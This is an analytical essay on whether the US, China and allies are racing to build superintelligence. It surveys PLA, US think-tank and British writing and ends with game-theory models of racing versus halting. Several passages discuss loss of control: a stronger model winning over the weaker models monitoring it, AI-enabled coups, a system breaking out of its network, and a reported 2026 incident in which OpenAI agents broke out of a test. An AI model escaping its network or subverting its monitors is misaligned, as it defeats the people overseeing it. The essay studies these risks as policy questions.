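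The institute published a poll alongside the statement, but it covered American adults, not officers. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, because a person can want regulation and still want to beat China.

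In December 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, republished *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article from The Dispatch on whether humanity should prevent AGI. The article argues that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control or survive it. It warns that such a system might improve itself into a superintelligence before anyone noticed, and could then give its designer enormous power or escape control. It says governments should acknowledge how little they know and still take precautions against the worst outcomes.

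Daniel Castro, a technology-policy analyst rather than a defence official, argued the opposite in the same publication, in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025). He says calls for a ban rest on speculation, and that a ban would weaken the economy and national security and hold back science. He regards today's systems as tools and would monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems instead.

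Castro is right that nobody has observed a superintelligence, but the commentator concedes this uncertainty and argues that it is a reason for precaution. Castro's description of current AI is also outdated, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. His case for audits is stronger, at least while auditors can still understand the systems.

### Control, coming first and stopping

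Beall and Zweibelson both doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence today. Beall says nobody yet knows how to build advanced systems that people can reliably steer. He wants research on this at the scale of the Manhattan Project, and an off switch that even a superhuman system could not override. Zweibelson considers using weaker, trusted models to watch a stronger one, an idea he takes from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, but he fears that the stronger model would win over the models watching it. In Hopkins's plan, by contrast, the adversary has a superintelligence that serves it. If Beall is right, that adversary would be in as much danger as everyone else.

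Zweibelson thinks the democracies have to win the race to AGI, because he expects an authoritarian government to use it to crush all opposition. But he admits that they could win and still be destroyed by their own machine, and that fear of a Chinese victory could push them into risks they would otherwise refuse. He would therefore seek a longer lead through sanctions, export controls, tighter secrecy and data centres in the United States. He writes that a lead of three to six months might be too little, but one or two years might leave time to slow down before the final step to superintelligence.

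Emil Michael estimates the United States' lead at six to 12 months, which is at best the minimum that Zweibelson's plan needs. More time would also help only if researchers solved the control problem within it, and Zweibelson gives little reason to expect that. Beall agrees with Zweibelson about export controls and most of the other ways to hold China back, but thinks no lead is long enough to make the second race winnable.

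Zweibelson is also more doubtful that anyone can stop the development of AGI. He says humanity is heading for AGI "unavoidably", but elsewhere he considers an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. It would have to come before the first AGI exists, and he doubts authoritarian governments would accept real restrictions. But he allows that the people, chips and power an AGI project needs may, for now, make it visible enough for international enforcement if governments are willing.

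Beall argues that the race can still be stopped, at least for now. He has heard members of Congress and people in industry say it is too late, which he calls "simply not true". He would make any deal depend on verification, so Zweibelson's doubts about authoritarian governments do not fully answer him. Washington would not have to trust Beijing under such a treaty, as long as it could catch Beijing cheating in time to respond.

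## What have the Chinese and other armed forces said?

Beall and Zweibelson both make claims about what Beijing would do with a superintelligence, but the Chinese military has also published on the subject. The fullest known text is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published on 21 January 2025 in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

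The authors, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, work at the College of Joint Operations of China's National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Xi Jinping personally signed the order for one of Hu's decorations, and Hu's audio course on the science of war had been played more than 33 million times by 2020.

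Rong and Hu spell out the Chinese term once and then use the English letters "AGI", so they probably don't mean general-purpose software. But they use the term inconsistently. An editor's note defines AGI as human-level intelligence, while Rong and Hu count today's large language models as a form of it and elsewhere imagine an AGI that surpasses people, which would be superintelligence.

### War with AGI

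Rong and Hu think AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They acknowledge that cyber weapons once looked revolutionary and now seem overrated, and that many people expect AI to prove overrated too. But they think AGI differs from cyber weapons, mainly because it would speed up science and technology.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars start when one side misjudges the other's strength or will. If he is right, accurate AGI assessments of both might make war rarer. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would make fewer mistakes than human analysts, but they do not expect peace to follow, because some wars have other causes. They also argue that an AGI would create a new "artificial intelligence fog", since it would be opaque and unpredictable and nobody has experience of using one. A government with excellent predictions might also become overconfident and take desperate gambles.

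Rong and Hu then argue that AGI would favour the attacker, because fast swarms of intelligent weapons are hard to stop. In their view, the best defence would be to strike first, and war would become more likely because every country would know this. Zweibelson fears that a country without AGI will attack to stop a rival from getting it. Rong and Hu are writing about countries that already have AGI weapons, so the danger they describe would remain after the race to develop AGI was over. They do not consider whether AGI might strengthen defences just as much.

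They say AGI would also spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, because it is simple to build into other systems. Countries might send immature AGI weapons into battle, and cheap ones could start a new arms race, much as recent wars have led small and medium-sized states to seek drones.

Rong and Hu doubt that AGI could be the ultimate deterrent, a weapon too powerful for anyone to use. They argue that each side would struggle to judge what the other's AGI could do and would easily overestimate it. They also argue that if humans keep the authority to give the order to fire, the threat loses much of its force, and if they hand it over, machines decide who lives and dies.

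Rong and Hu cite an experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), as evidence that machines might fire too readily. All five language models in its simulated crises tended to escalate, and some launched nuclear strikes even when the scenario began neutrally. Rong and Hu credit the work to Cornell University, a mistake common in press reports. The researchers were from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme. The experiment is weak evidence about AGI because the models were ordinary chatbots.

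Rong and Hu discuss whether people could control an AGI that surpassed them. They quote the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says he has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and add that some research teams believe humans may be unable to supervise a superintelligence. They call the matter "worthy of deep reflection" but do not pursue it. Later they insist that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values, without explaining how that could work if Hinton is right. They still say more about loss of control than Hegseth and his senior officials have, though the subject is easier for a professor to raise than for a minister.

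Rong and Hu also worry about persuasion. They borrow the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that a machine with a command of language doesn't need killer robots, because it can get people to pull the trigger. Such a machine could create a false picture of the battlefield and shape public opinion before any fighting started. Zweibelson's "phantasmal war" is much the same idea.

The article ends with advice to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously. The first tasks it sets are to learn to cooperate with AGI and to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary using it. Rong and Hu do not suggest that anyone should limit AGI's development, alone or by agreement.

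In an afterword, the editor, Ye Chaoyang, writes, "Technological development is unstoppable and no one can halt it," and adds that whoever sees where technology is heading will be better placed to win. Ye gives no argument for the first claim, which is about technology in general, so it hardly counts as a considered rejection of a treaty on AGI. Ye also says that people who believe AI is 90 per cent of the way to its goal keep discovering that they have barely passed 10 per cent. If that is true, governments have more time to agree on limits, though Ye does not draw that conclusion.

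### What one article proves

Editors at PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, check that its contents fit party and military positions, and Xinhua, the state news agency, reposted this article. The article therefore shows that worries about first strikes and loss of control had reached the PLA's top academy by January 2025, and that the editors considered them fit to print. Hu's standing makes it hard to dismiss as futurism, but it is an essay in a discussion section, not official policy. It is also not evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, because the authors treat AGI as something that will arrive and never say who will build it.

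Three weeks earlier, the newspaper had published a more sceptical article arguing that AI works within fixed algorithmic limits, often lacks originality and cannot replace human commanders, as The Week (2025) reported.

Chinese military writing since then seems to have been mostly about practical matters. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), reviewed more than 100 articles that PLA-affiliated journals published between January 2024 and July 2025. The vast majority of the research was about weapons and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The PLA authors worried about a shortage of battlefield data, officers who do not understand AI, and "information cocoons", in which commanders overlook any option the software doesn't offer. They wrote little about uncontrolled AI or escalation.

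Wang and colleagues could not explain the silence. PLA authors may not take these risks seriously, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may regard them as a job for civilian safety researchers. The silence is not complete, since Rong and Hu published during the same period and PLA Daily's theory articles of 2023 had already listed loss of human control and unintended escalation among the risks of military AI. Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for military action, but their example was "an individual hegemonic country", evidently the United States. PLA authors may find it easier to publish a warning about escalation when it concerns American actions.

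The PLA's procurement records are often better evidence of its priorities than essays are, because they show what it wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. It covers command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, so it would probably have missed any interest in AGI as such.

In April 2026, PLA Daily called AI-driven warfare in the campaign against Iran a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. That commentary was about AI that armies already use. No later PLA article seems to have discussed Rong and Hu's questions at similar length, but much of the PLA's writing is unavailable in English, and some is not public.

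### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

The PLA's essays are about fighting with AGI, which a country can prepare for without trying to build AGI itself. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson argues that China's government is trying to build it. His evidence starts with the 2017 national AI plan, which included theories of general AI among its research goals. Beijing's city government and two ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held general AI competitions in 2023, and Shanghai announced a programme in April 2025 that covered embodied and brain-inspired intelligence, among other subfields. That same month, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. The national "AI+" plan followed in August, with milestones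 for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Johnson regards frontier research and wide adoption as parts of one strategy. If he is right, evidence that Beijing cares about adoption does not show that it is indifferent to AGI. That is a fair point, but many of the documents he cites fit the modest, "general-purpose" meaning of the Chinese term at least as well as they fit AGI. He says that AGI was at the core of national industrial strategy by mid-2025, and cites a June meeting at the industry ministry. But officials there discussed "general large models" alongside "industry-specific large models", which sounds like a distinction between broad and narrow software. He also treats a 2018 speech by Xi as a blueprint that presupposed AGI, though he concedes that Xi never used the term.

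Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, reads many of the same texts and reaches the opposite conclusion. The 2017 plan mentions general AI once in passing, the AI+ plan does not refer to it directly, and Xi did not mention it to the Politburo in 2025. A 2023 Politburo readout used the term, but People's Daily, the party's newspaper, later explained it as the opposite of AI built for a single task. The newspaper also called it "strong AI" that can generalise as people do, which is close to AGI, so its explanation supports Chan less than he suggests.

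Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, thinks Chinese officials see AI as something like electricity or the internet, which nobody "won". They are also unsure that current methods lead to AGI, and they do not expect the first country to reach it to stay ahead permanently. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference at Tsinghua University that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical path once someone has shown it works. A government that believed this could save a great deal of money by letting the Americans go first. This would fail only if the first superintelligence could stop everyone else from building one.

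Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke had made a similar case in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers consider today's methods a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. They think the real race is between American companies, which use the fear of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. According to MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military*, Ó hÉigeartaigh also warns that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling if it gives people a reason to cut corners on safety. But he admits that he can't see into China's defence sector, where a secret programme would most likely be.

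Chinese companies are much more open about wanting AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". Zhipu's chief executive says his company exists to explore what AGI ultimately is, and Alibaba's Wu is aiming for a superintelligence that he expects to improve itself. Some of this is marketing. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about the hype. The laboratories may also mean something less dramatic by AGI than American ones do. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, reports that they define it as "smart enough to do human work".

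An executive can want AGI and still deny that China is racing for it. Moonshot's founder says he named the company for its mission to reach AGI. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, sat on a Davos panel that broadly agreed China is treating AI as a productivity upgrade for the whole economy.

Chinese laboratories are short of chips. Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team said in January 2026 that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much computing power. At that ratio, a model that an American company could train in a month on all its chips would take a Chinese rival between ten months and more than eight years on all of its own. The gap between their models is much smaller, and an opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts it at two to three months. After two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, were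 released in 2026, an article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Chinese laboratories were not focused on the frontier. Emil Michael alleges that their progress comes from distilling American models, but it is hard to tell from outside how much of it does.

The best evidence that the Chinese state wants AGI in the full sense is its funding of institutes such as BIGAI. CSET reports that BIGAI's director, Song-Chun Zhu, told high-level state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. Zhu was trying to persuade the government, which may not have agreed. BIGAI has chosen to study the brain and develop AI that learns big tasks from small amounts of data, rather than build giant language models. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes other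 leading state-funded institutes that are also exploring alternatives to such models. If one of these approaches worked, it might need far less computing power, and a limit on large training runs could miss it.

Chan suggests judging Beijing by its actions. If it were sprinting towards AGI, he argues, it would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible, take over private companies' data centres and stop laboratories from publishing their best models. In February 2026 he saw none of this. Some things have changed since. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a report that government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. Asia Society reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. These are weak signs of a race, especially as DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its models.

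The public evidence better supports Chan and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. Beijing funds some AGI research but does not appear to be racing. This does little to support a unilateral US halt, because companies such as DeepSeek want AGI for their own reasons and Beijing would only have to let them continue. It does strengthen the case for a mutual halt, since Beijing should find it easier to give up a goal it has not clearly adopted than a national priority.

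### Britain, NATO and other allies

No British or NATO policy devoted to superintelligence seems to be public, though longer documents may touch on it. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 strategy describes AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies" that may let machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence. In March 2024 the ministry and the Foreign Office commissioned a study of military AI from RAND Europe. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* found that discussions often focus on autonomous weapons or AGI to the detriment of other subjects, and on risks more than opportunities. The study was outside advice, not the ministry's position, and it predates the advances of 2025 and 2026. AGI probably deserves more of the ministry's attention now.

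*Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, from NATO's science organisation, names "the race for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and quantum superiority" as one of six trends for the next 20 years. Superiority here means being ahead of rivals, not superintelligence. Analysts who work with defence ministries disagree about whether "race" is the right word. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), which an Austrian institute produced in cooperation with the country's defence ministry, is subtitled "The Race That Isn't One". *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a think-tank workshop in Canada, concludes that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years.

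A former British defence secretary has gone much further, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London. The author had long believed that nuclear war was the most dangerous threat to humanity, after seeing confidential information about the destruction it would bring. Like Mullen's signature, this is the personal view of someone who has left office. But the author also presents a ban as good for Britain, saying the country's "AI sovereignty" depends on it, whereas American officials usually talk about restraint as a sacrifice of national power. A country that is unlikely to build the first superintelligence would give up little under a ban that bound everyone, and would avoid depending on whoever built it first.

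## Is a domestic superintelligence safer for a country than a rival's?

Officials who say that the United States must stay ahead of China rarely explain why coming second would be so dangerous. In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, turned the goal of staying ahead into a proposal. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. It described AGI as something that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which amounts to superintelligence. Congress does not appear to have set up the programme.

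The case for a project like this has five steps, which its supporters seldom set out separately:

1. Superintelligence is feasible soon.
2. It would give its owner decisive power over other countries.
3. The first country to build it would keep its lead.
4. A rival will build it if we stop.
5. We can control what we build.

Winning the race to build a superintelligence is worthless if nobody can control it, even if every other claim on the list is true. If a rival would not build one alone, the United States could stop without losing much.

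In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described five dangers of AGI to senators. The one that made the news was a "wonder weapon". AGI could also shift the balance of power more gradually as armed forces adopt it, help amateurs build dangerous weapons, act independently in the world, or cause conflict among the countries racing to develop it. Only the wonder weapon and the shift in the balance of power are reasons to want one's own country to be first. An AGI that escaped would be dangerous whoever had built it, and racing increases the danger of conflict.

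### How soon, and how powerful?

Experts whom RAND consulted disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thought this would count as AGI, and even as ASI, by almost any reasonable definition that left out robotics. He also expected AI to be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, which was too early. Still, progress since then has been much closer to his forecast than to hers, and a government would be unwise to assume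 that it has 15 years.

The best support for the claim that superintelligence would give its owner decisive power is Mitre's example of a company whose new model can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of people. If the model found enough flaws in an enemy's networks, the company could disable the enemy's defences in a single attack.

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection, doubts that even superintelligence would free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If one country built a perfect missile shield, its rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities, perhaps by the same routes as illegal drugs. If an AGI learned to break into the computers that control nuclear weapons, their owner could disconnect them from every outside network. An AGI also could not predict a general's line of attack if he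 chose it by flipping a coin in private. A disarming first strike would need an enormous number of things to go right, and nobody could test it beforehand. A country that can destroy some of an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the invader's drones are. Fearon concludes that neither a wonder weapon nor a shift in the balance of power is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race.

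Fearon's argument is strongest against the fear of invasion. A country could keep its territory and still lose most of its markets and allies to a rival with far better technology. Fearon admits he has no answer if an AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons, though he notes that nuclear war might then be among the lesser worries. The limits he describes are also less certain for a superintelligence than for a human-level AGI, since he doubts anyone can usefully define what a superintelligence could do. An article in Lawfare argues that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who develops it.

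Like Zweibelson, Karl Mueller of RAND thinks the claim that superintelligence would give a country decisive power could cause a war even if it is false, because leaders act on what they believe about a technology.

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, who once worked on Joe Biden's national security staff, examined what would happen if one superpower got well ahead in AGI. His report for the Center for a New American Security, *Superpowers and AGI*, treats the arrival of AGI as a hypothesis. According to a summary in the Italian newspaper Il Quotidiano del Sud, *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Stokes argues that having AGI first would not automatically bring supremacy, because a country would have to turn it into economic growth, political influence and military strength. He names five ways AGI could change the balance of power: faster growth, more influence over the world's information,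 new military capabilities, wider political effects, and loss of control, which could weaken the country that got AGI first.

That is a more useful picture than a single finish line, at least for AGI. A superintelligence might do much of the converting itself, by designing the weapons and planning the factories. But somebody would still have to build the factories, which would give rivals time to respond.

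### How long would a lead last?

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because some compare the models that companies have released, while others compare the hardware available to build the next ones. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says that the gap between models is now far smaller than the year or more that people once assumed. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI.

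| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael, May 2026 | 6 to 12 months | An official's judgement of the overall lead |
| Epoch AI | About 7 months | How far Chinese models trail American ones in capability |
| The Cipher Brief, April 2026 | 2 to 3 months | The gap between frontier models |
| CFR, May 2025 | 75 per cent against 15 per cent | Each country's share of the world's GPU cluster performance |
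| Lin Junyang of Alibaba, January 2026 | 10 to 100 times | Computing power of American laboratories relative to Chinese ones |

The estimates in months depend mostly on models that outsiders can test. A company may have a much better model that it has not released. A Chinese model may also match an American one on a benchmark but not in daily work. JPMorganChase, whose research centre has studied the competition, warns decision-makers against relying on snapshots of capability and neglecting slower changes.

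The hardware gap may matter more. If the value of AGI lies in running a million artificial programmers, a country with five times the computing power can run roughly five times as many. It would keep that advantage even if its rival stole the model on the first day. Such theft is plausible. In 2025 Brundage cited RAND research finding that frontier companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. He expected other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they had to run the models they obtained.

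None of these estimates shows that a lead would last. As in Hopkins's thesis, whether one would last depends on how fast the first superintelligence could improve itself, and nobody has evidence about that yet.

A different objection is that invention matters less than adoption. The Cipher Brief article argues that AI has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, and that the economic rewards go to whoever spreads it through industry first. It says China is probably ahead in adoption. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times, and China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. Downloads and chatbot users are poor measures of national power, but the robots would help a country use AI in manufacturing.

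In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country that adopted AI later but had fewer accidents could overtake one that adopted it earlier. He describes five races: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global AI market, to use AI in the armed forces, and to avoid a disastrous collapse in safety standards. In his view, inventing AGI would only begin a longer competition, in which countries benefit from using it and suffer when it goes wrong. One survey found that only a fifth of companies already using AI had mature rules for governing autonomous agents.

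Jackson applies this objection only to futures between abundance and catastrophe, which is an important limitation. If AI spreads the way electricity did, adoption probably matters more than invention. But firms now take years to absorb a new technology, and a superintelligence could shorten that by writing the software and reorganising the firms. That would weaken the objection, though chips, power and machinery would still take time.

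Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose an alternative to an all-out race. They think the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is a serious danger to the United States. They would make the AI industry more resilient so that the country could ride out the transition to AGI, drawing on how the nuclear rivalry became stable during the Cold War. This strategy is attractive if the country could survive coming second, but it would do little against a superintelligence that could defeat any defence.

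### Would a rival carry on alone?

China does not appear to be racing towards AGI, and Stokes agrees that it has not made AGI a formal national goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to shortages in the industry as well as to Beijing's policy, and says that Chinese developers are competing in other ways. Panellists at a Federation of American Scientists forum cautioned against calling the competition a simple or symmetric race.

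The belief that China is racing has been around in Washington for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned in 2021 that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". The commissioners, many of them from the industry, wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial suppliers. Their interest in the answer is a reason to check the claim against Chinese evidence, though it does not make them wrong.

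Chinese companies may depend on American progress, which is a bigger problem for opponents of a unilateral halt. Michael says they distil American models, and Tencent's chief scientist says Chinese teams can quickly repeat an approach once someone has shown that it works. If both are right, a halt in the United States would leave Chinese developers with nothing new to copy. Their progress would slow but probably not stop, because DeepSeek and others want AGI for their own reasons.

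Beijing's choice also depends on what Washington does. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a repost of an essay on American strategy, says that whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how fast AI is advancing and how hard it looks to catch up. American export controls affect how hard it looks to catch up. The claim that a rival will build superintelligence if the United States stops therefore depends partly on American policy, and a highly public American race could help make it true.

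### Who would control it?

If the United States and China could each control their own superintelligence, most Americans would have good reason to prefer their own country's. Anthropic argues for this with two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies set the rules for AI and are in the best position to talk to China about safety. In the other, Washington has failed to close the gaps in its chip controls, Chinese companies have caught up with or overtaken American ones, and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it has a commercial interest in tighter controls. Its worry about repression is still reasonable, and people living under an authoritarian government would have even more cause to share it.

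Beijing can make the same argument about an American superintelligence, and any government that considers a rival's superintelligence intolerable should expect the rival to think likewise. In his report, Stokes considers what Washington might do if China were about to reach AGI first, from diplomacy and faster American programmes to espionage, sabotage and, finally, missiles and bombs. He calls such strikes the most dangerous option, though some headlines made them sound like his main proposal. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, likened such talk to terrorism and called it a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology were turning into "fantasies of force". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* asks whether China would then be entitled to bomb American data centres in self-defence.

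A domestic superintelligence may not be safe for the country's own citizens. Fearon says that if AGI conferred godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because no safeguard could be strong enough to trust even one's own leaders with them. He cites research on "AI-enabled coups", in which a head of state, a general or a company executive takes power using an AI workforce loyal only to him. Constitutions restrain leaders partly because leaders need people to carry out their orders, and a ruler with enough obedient machines would need far fewer people.

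The claim that the builder would keep control is the weakest of the five. Brundage observes that it's getting easier to build systems that know what people want, but harder to ensure that they care. Even a system with a harmless goal, such as advancing mathematics, might break out of its network to pursue that goal with less interference. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, though they were far from superintelligent. Competition makes the problem worse. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did, and outside testers often had days or weeks with a model that a company might once have held back for months.

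Kreps defends speed on other grounds. She thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the dangerous one, because governments guess at each other's progress and assume the worst. In her view, a faster and more open approach would shorten that period, and AGI might then help leaders predict how a crisis would unfold. Her argument depends on rivals being open enough that each can follow the other's progress. That is hard to reconcile with the usual case for racing, because governments that expect a decisive advantage would have strong reason to hide their work.

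In *The Race to What?*, a newsletter written the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else. Such a system could in principle be obedient, but the more decisive its power, the more certain its builder has to be that it will obey, and the evidence for that does not yet exist.

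### A game with invented numbers

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how these claims interact. Suppose a government values its own victory at +10, its rival's victory at −10, a mutual halt at 0 and loss of control at −100. If both countries race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Let *p* be the chance that whoever builds the superintelligence loses control of it, and assume *p* is the same whether one country races or both do.

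If a country races alone, it wins and keeps control with probability 1 − *p*, and loses control with probability *p*:

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

If it stops while the rival races, it gets −10 when the rival keeps control and −100 when the rival does not:

−10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = −10 − 90*p*

If both countries race and the winner keeps control, each has an even chance of +10 or −10, which averages to 0. The expected payoff of racing is therefore −100*p*, which comes entirely from the danger that the winner loses control.

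| Our choice | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We halt | 0 | −10 − 90*p* |
| We race | 10 − 110*p* | −100*p* |

If the rival stops, racing is better than stopping only if 10 − 110*p* is above 0, so *p* must be below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the rival races, racing is better whenever −100*p* is greater than −10 − 90*p*, which is true for any *p* below 1, because a country that stops gives up its chance of winning but still suffers if the rival loses control.

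When *p* is 5 per cent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and get −5 each, although each would get 0 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to halt would not last, because each side would gain 4.5 by breaking it.

At 20 per cent, a country that raced alone would get −12, so neither has any reason to break a mutual halt. Neither can safely stop first, however, because stopping alone costs 28 and racing together costs 20. Both outcomes are stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other. If *q* is the chance that the rival will really halt, halting is better when

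*q* > (1 − *p*) / 10*p*

If the risk of losing control of a superintelligence is 10 per cent, a government needs to be 90 per cent sure it can trust its rival. At a 20 per cent risk it needs to be 40 per cent sure, and at 50 per cent only 10 per cent sure. People who disagree about whether to trust China may really be disagreeing about how dangerous superintelligence is.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for RAND with a different model. Their countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and one of them always ends up building AGI. The model is therefore about slowing down rather than halting. The winner gets *A*, the other country gets *B*, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while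 its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. Acceleration is the better choice whatever the rival does when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 30 per cent. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, and winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the expected gain is 1.6. If the shared harm is below 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is higher, mutual caution is as stable as mutual acceleration, and better for both.

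Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, while benefiting from ordinary AI in the meantime. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if careful development brings greater benefits before then than reckless development does. The accidents Jackson describes are a reason to think it might. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but the threat works only if the country making it can detect cheating.

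### What the result depends on

The figure of 1/11 depends entirely on how much a government values winning and how much it fears losing control. Someone who thinks that a superintelligence would cure most diseases and end poverty might value victory at +100, which would make racing alone worthwhile up to a *p* of 50 per cent. Someone who equates losing control with human extinction would score it far below −100 and stop at a much lower *p*.

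If a government considers the rival's victory as bad as losing control, at −100, racing alone against a rival who halts is still worthwhile only when *p* is below 1/11. But at a *p* of 20 per cent, the trust it needs in order to halt rises from 40 to about 79 per cent. People who say they would accept a halt in theory but could never rely on Beijing hold roughly this position. If a strategy for withstanding the rival's success halved the harm of coming second, the necessary trust would fall only modestly, from 40 to 33 per cent.

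The assumption that *p* is the same with one racer or two favours racing, and Brundage's evidence about cut corners suggests that this assumption is wrong. Suppose that a single developer with nobody close behind has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that a close race raises this to 20 per cent. Stopping alone then gives −19 and racing gives −20, so stopping is slightly better even though the rival carries on. This is the best argument for stopping alone, but it works only if the rival becomes more careful once its pursuer has dropped out, which it might not do if it suspected a secret programme.

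The most serious argument for racing also drops that assumption. Some people at American companies believe that they would be more careful than anyone else. If their chance of losing control were 10 per cent and the rival's 30 per cent, the United States would have an expected loss of 37 if it stopped alone and 19 if it raced. A mutual halt, with a loss of 0, would still be much better than either. The argument also requires the careful company to stay more careful during the race, when it would feel the most pressure to hurry.

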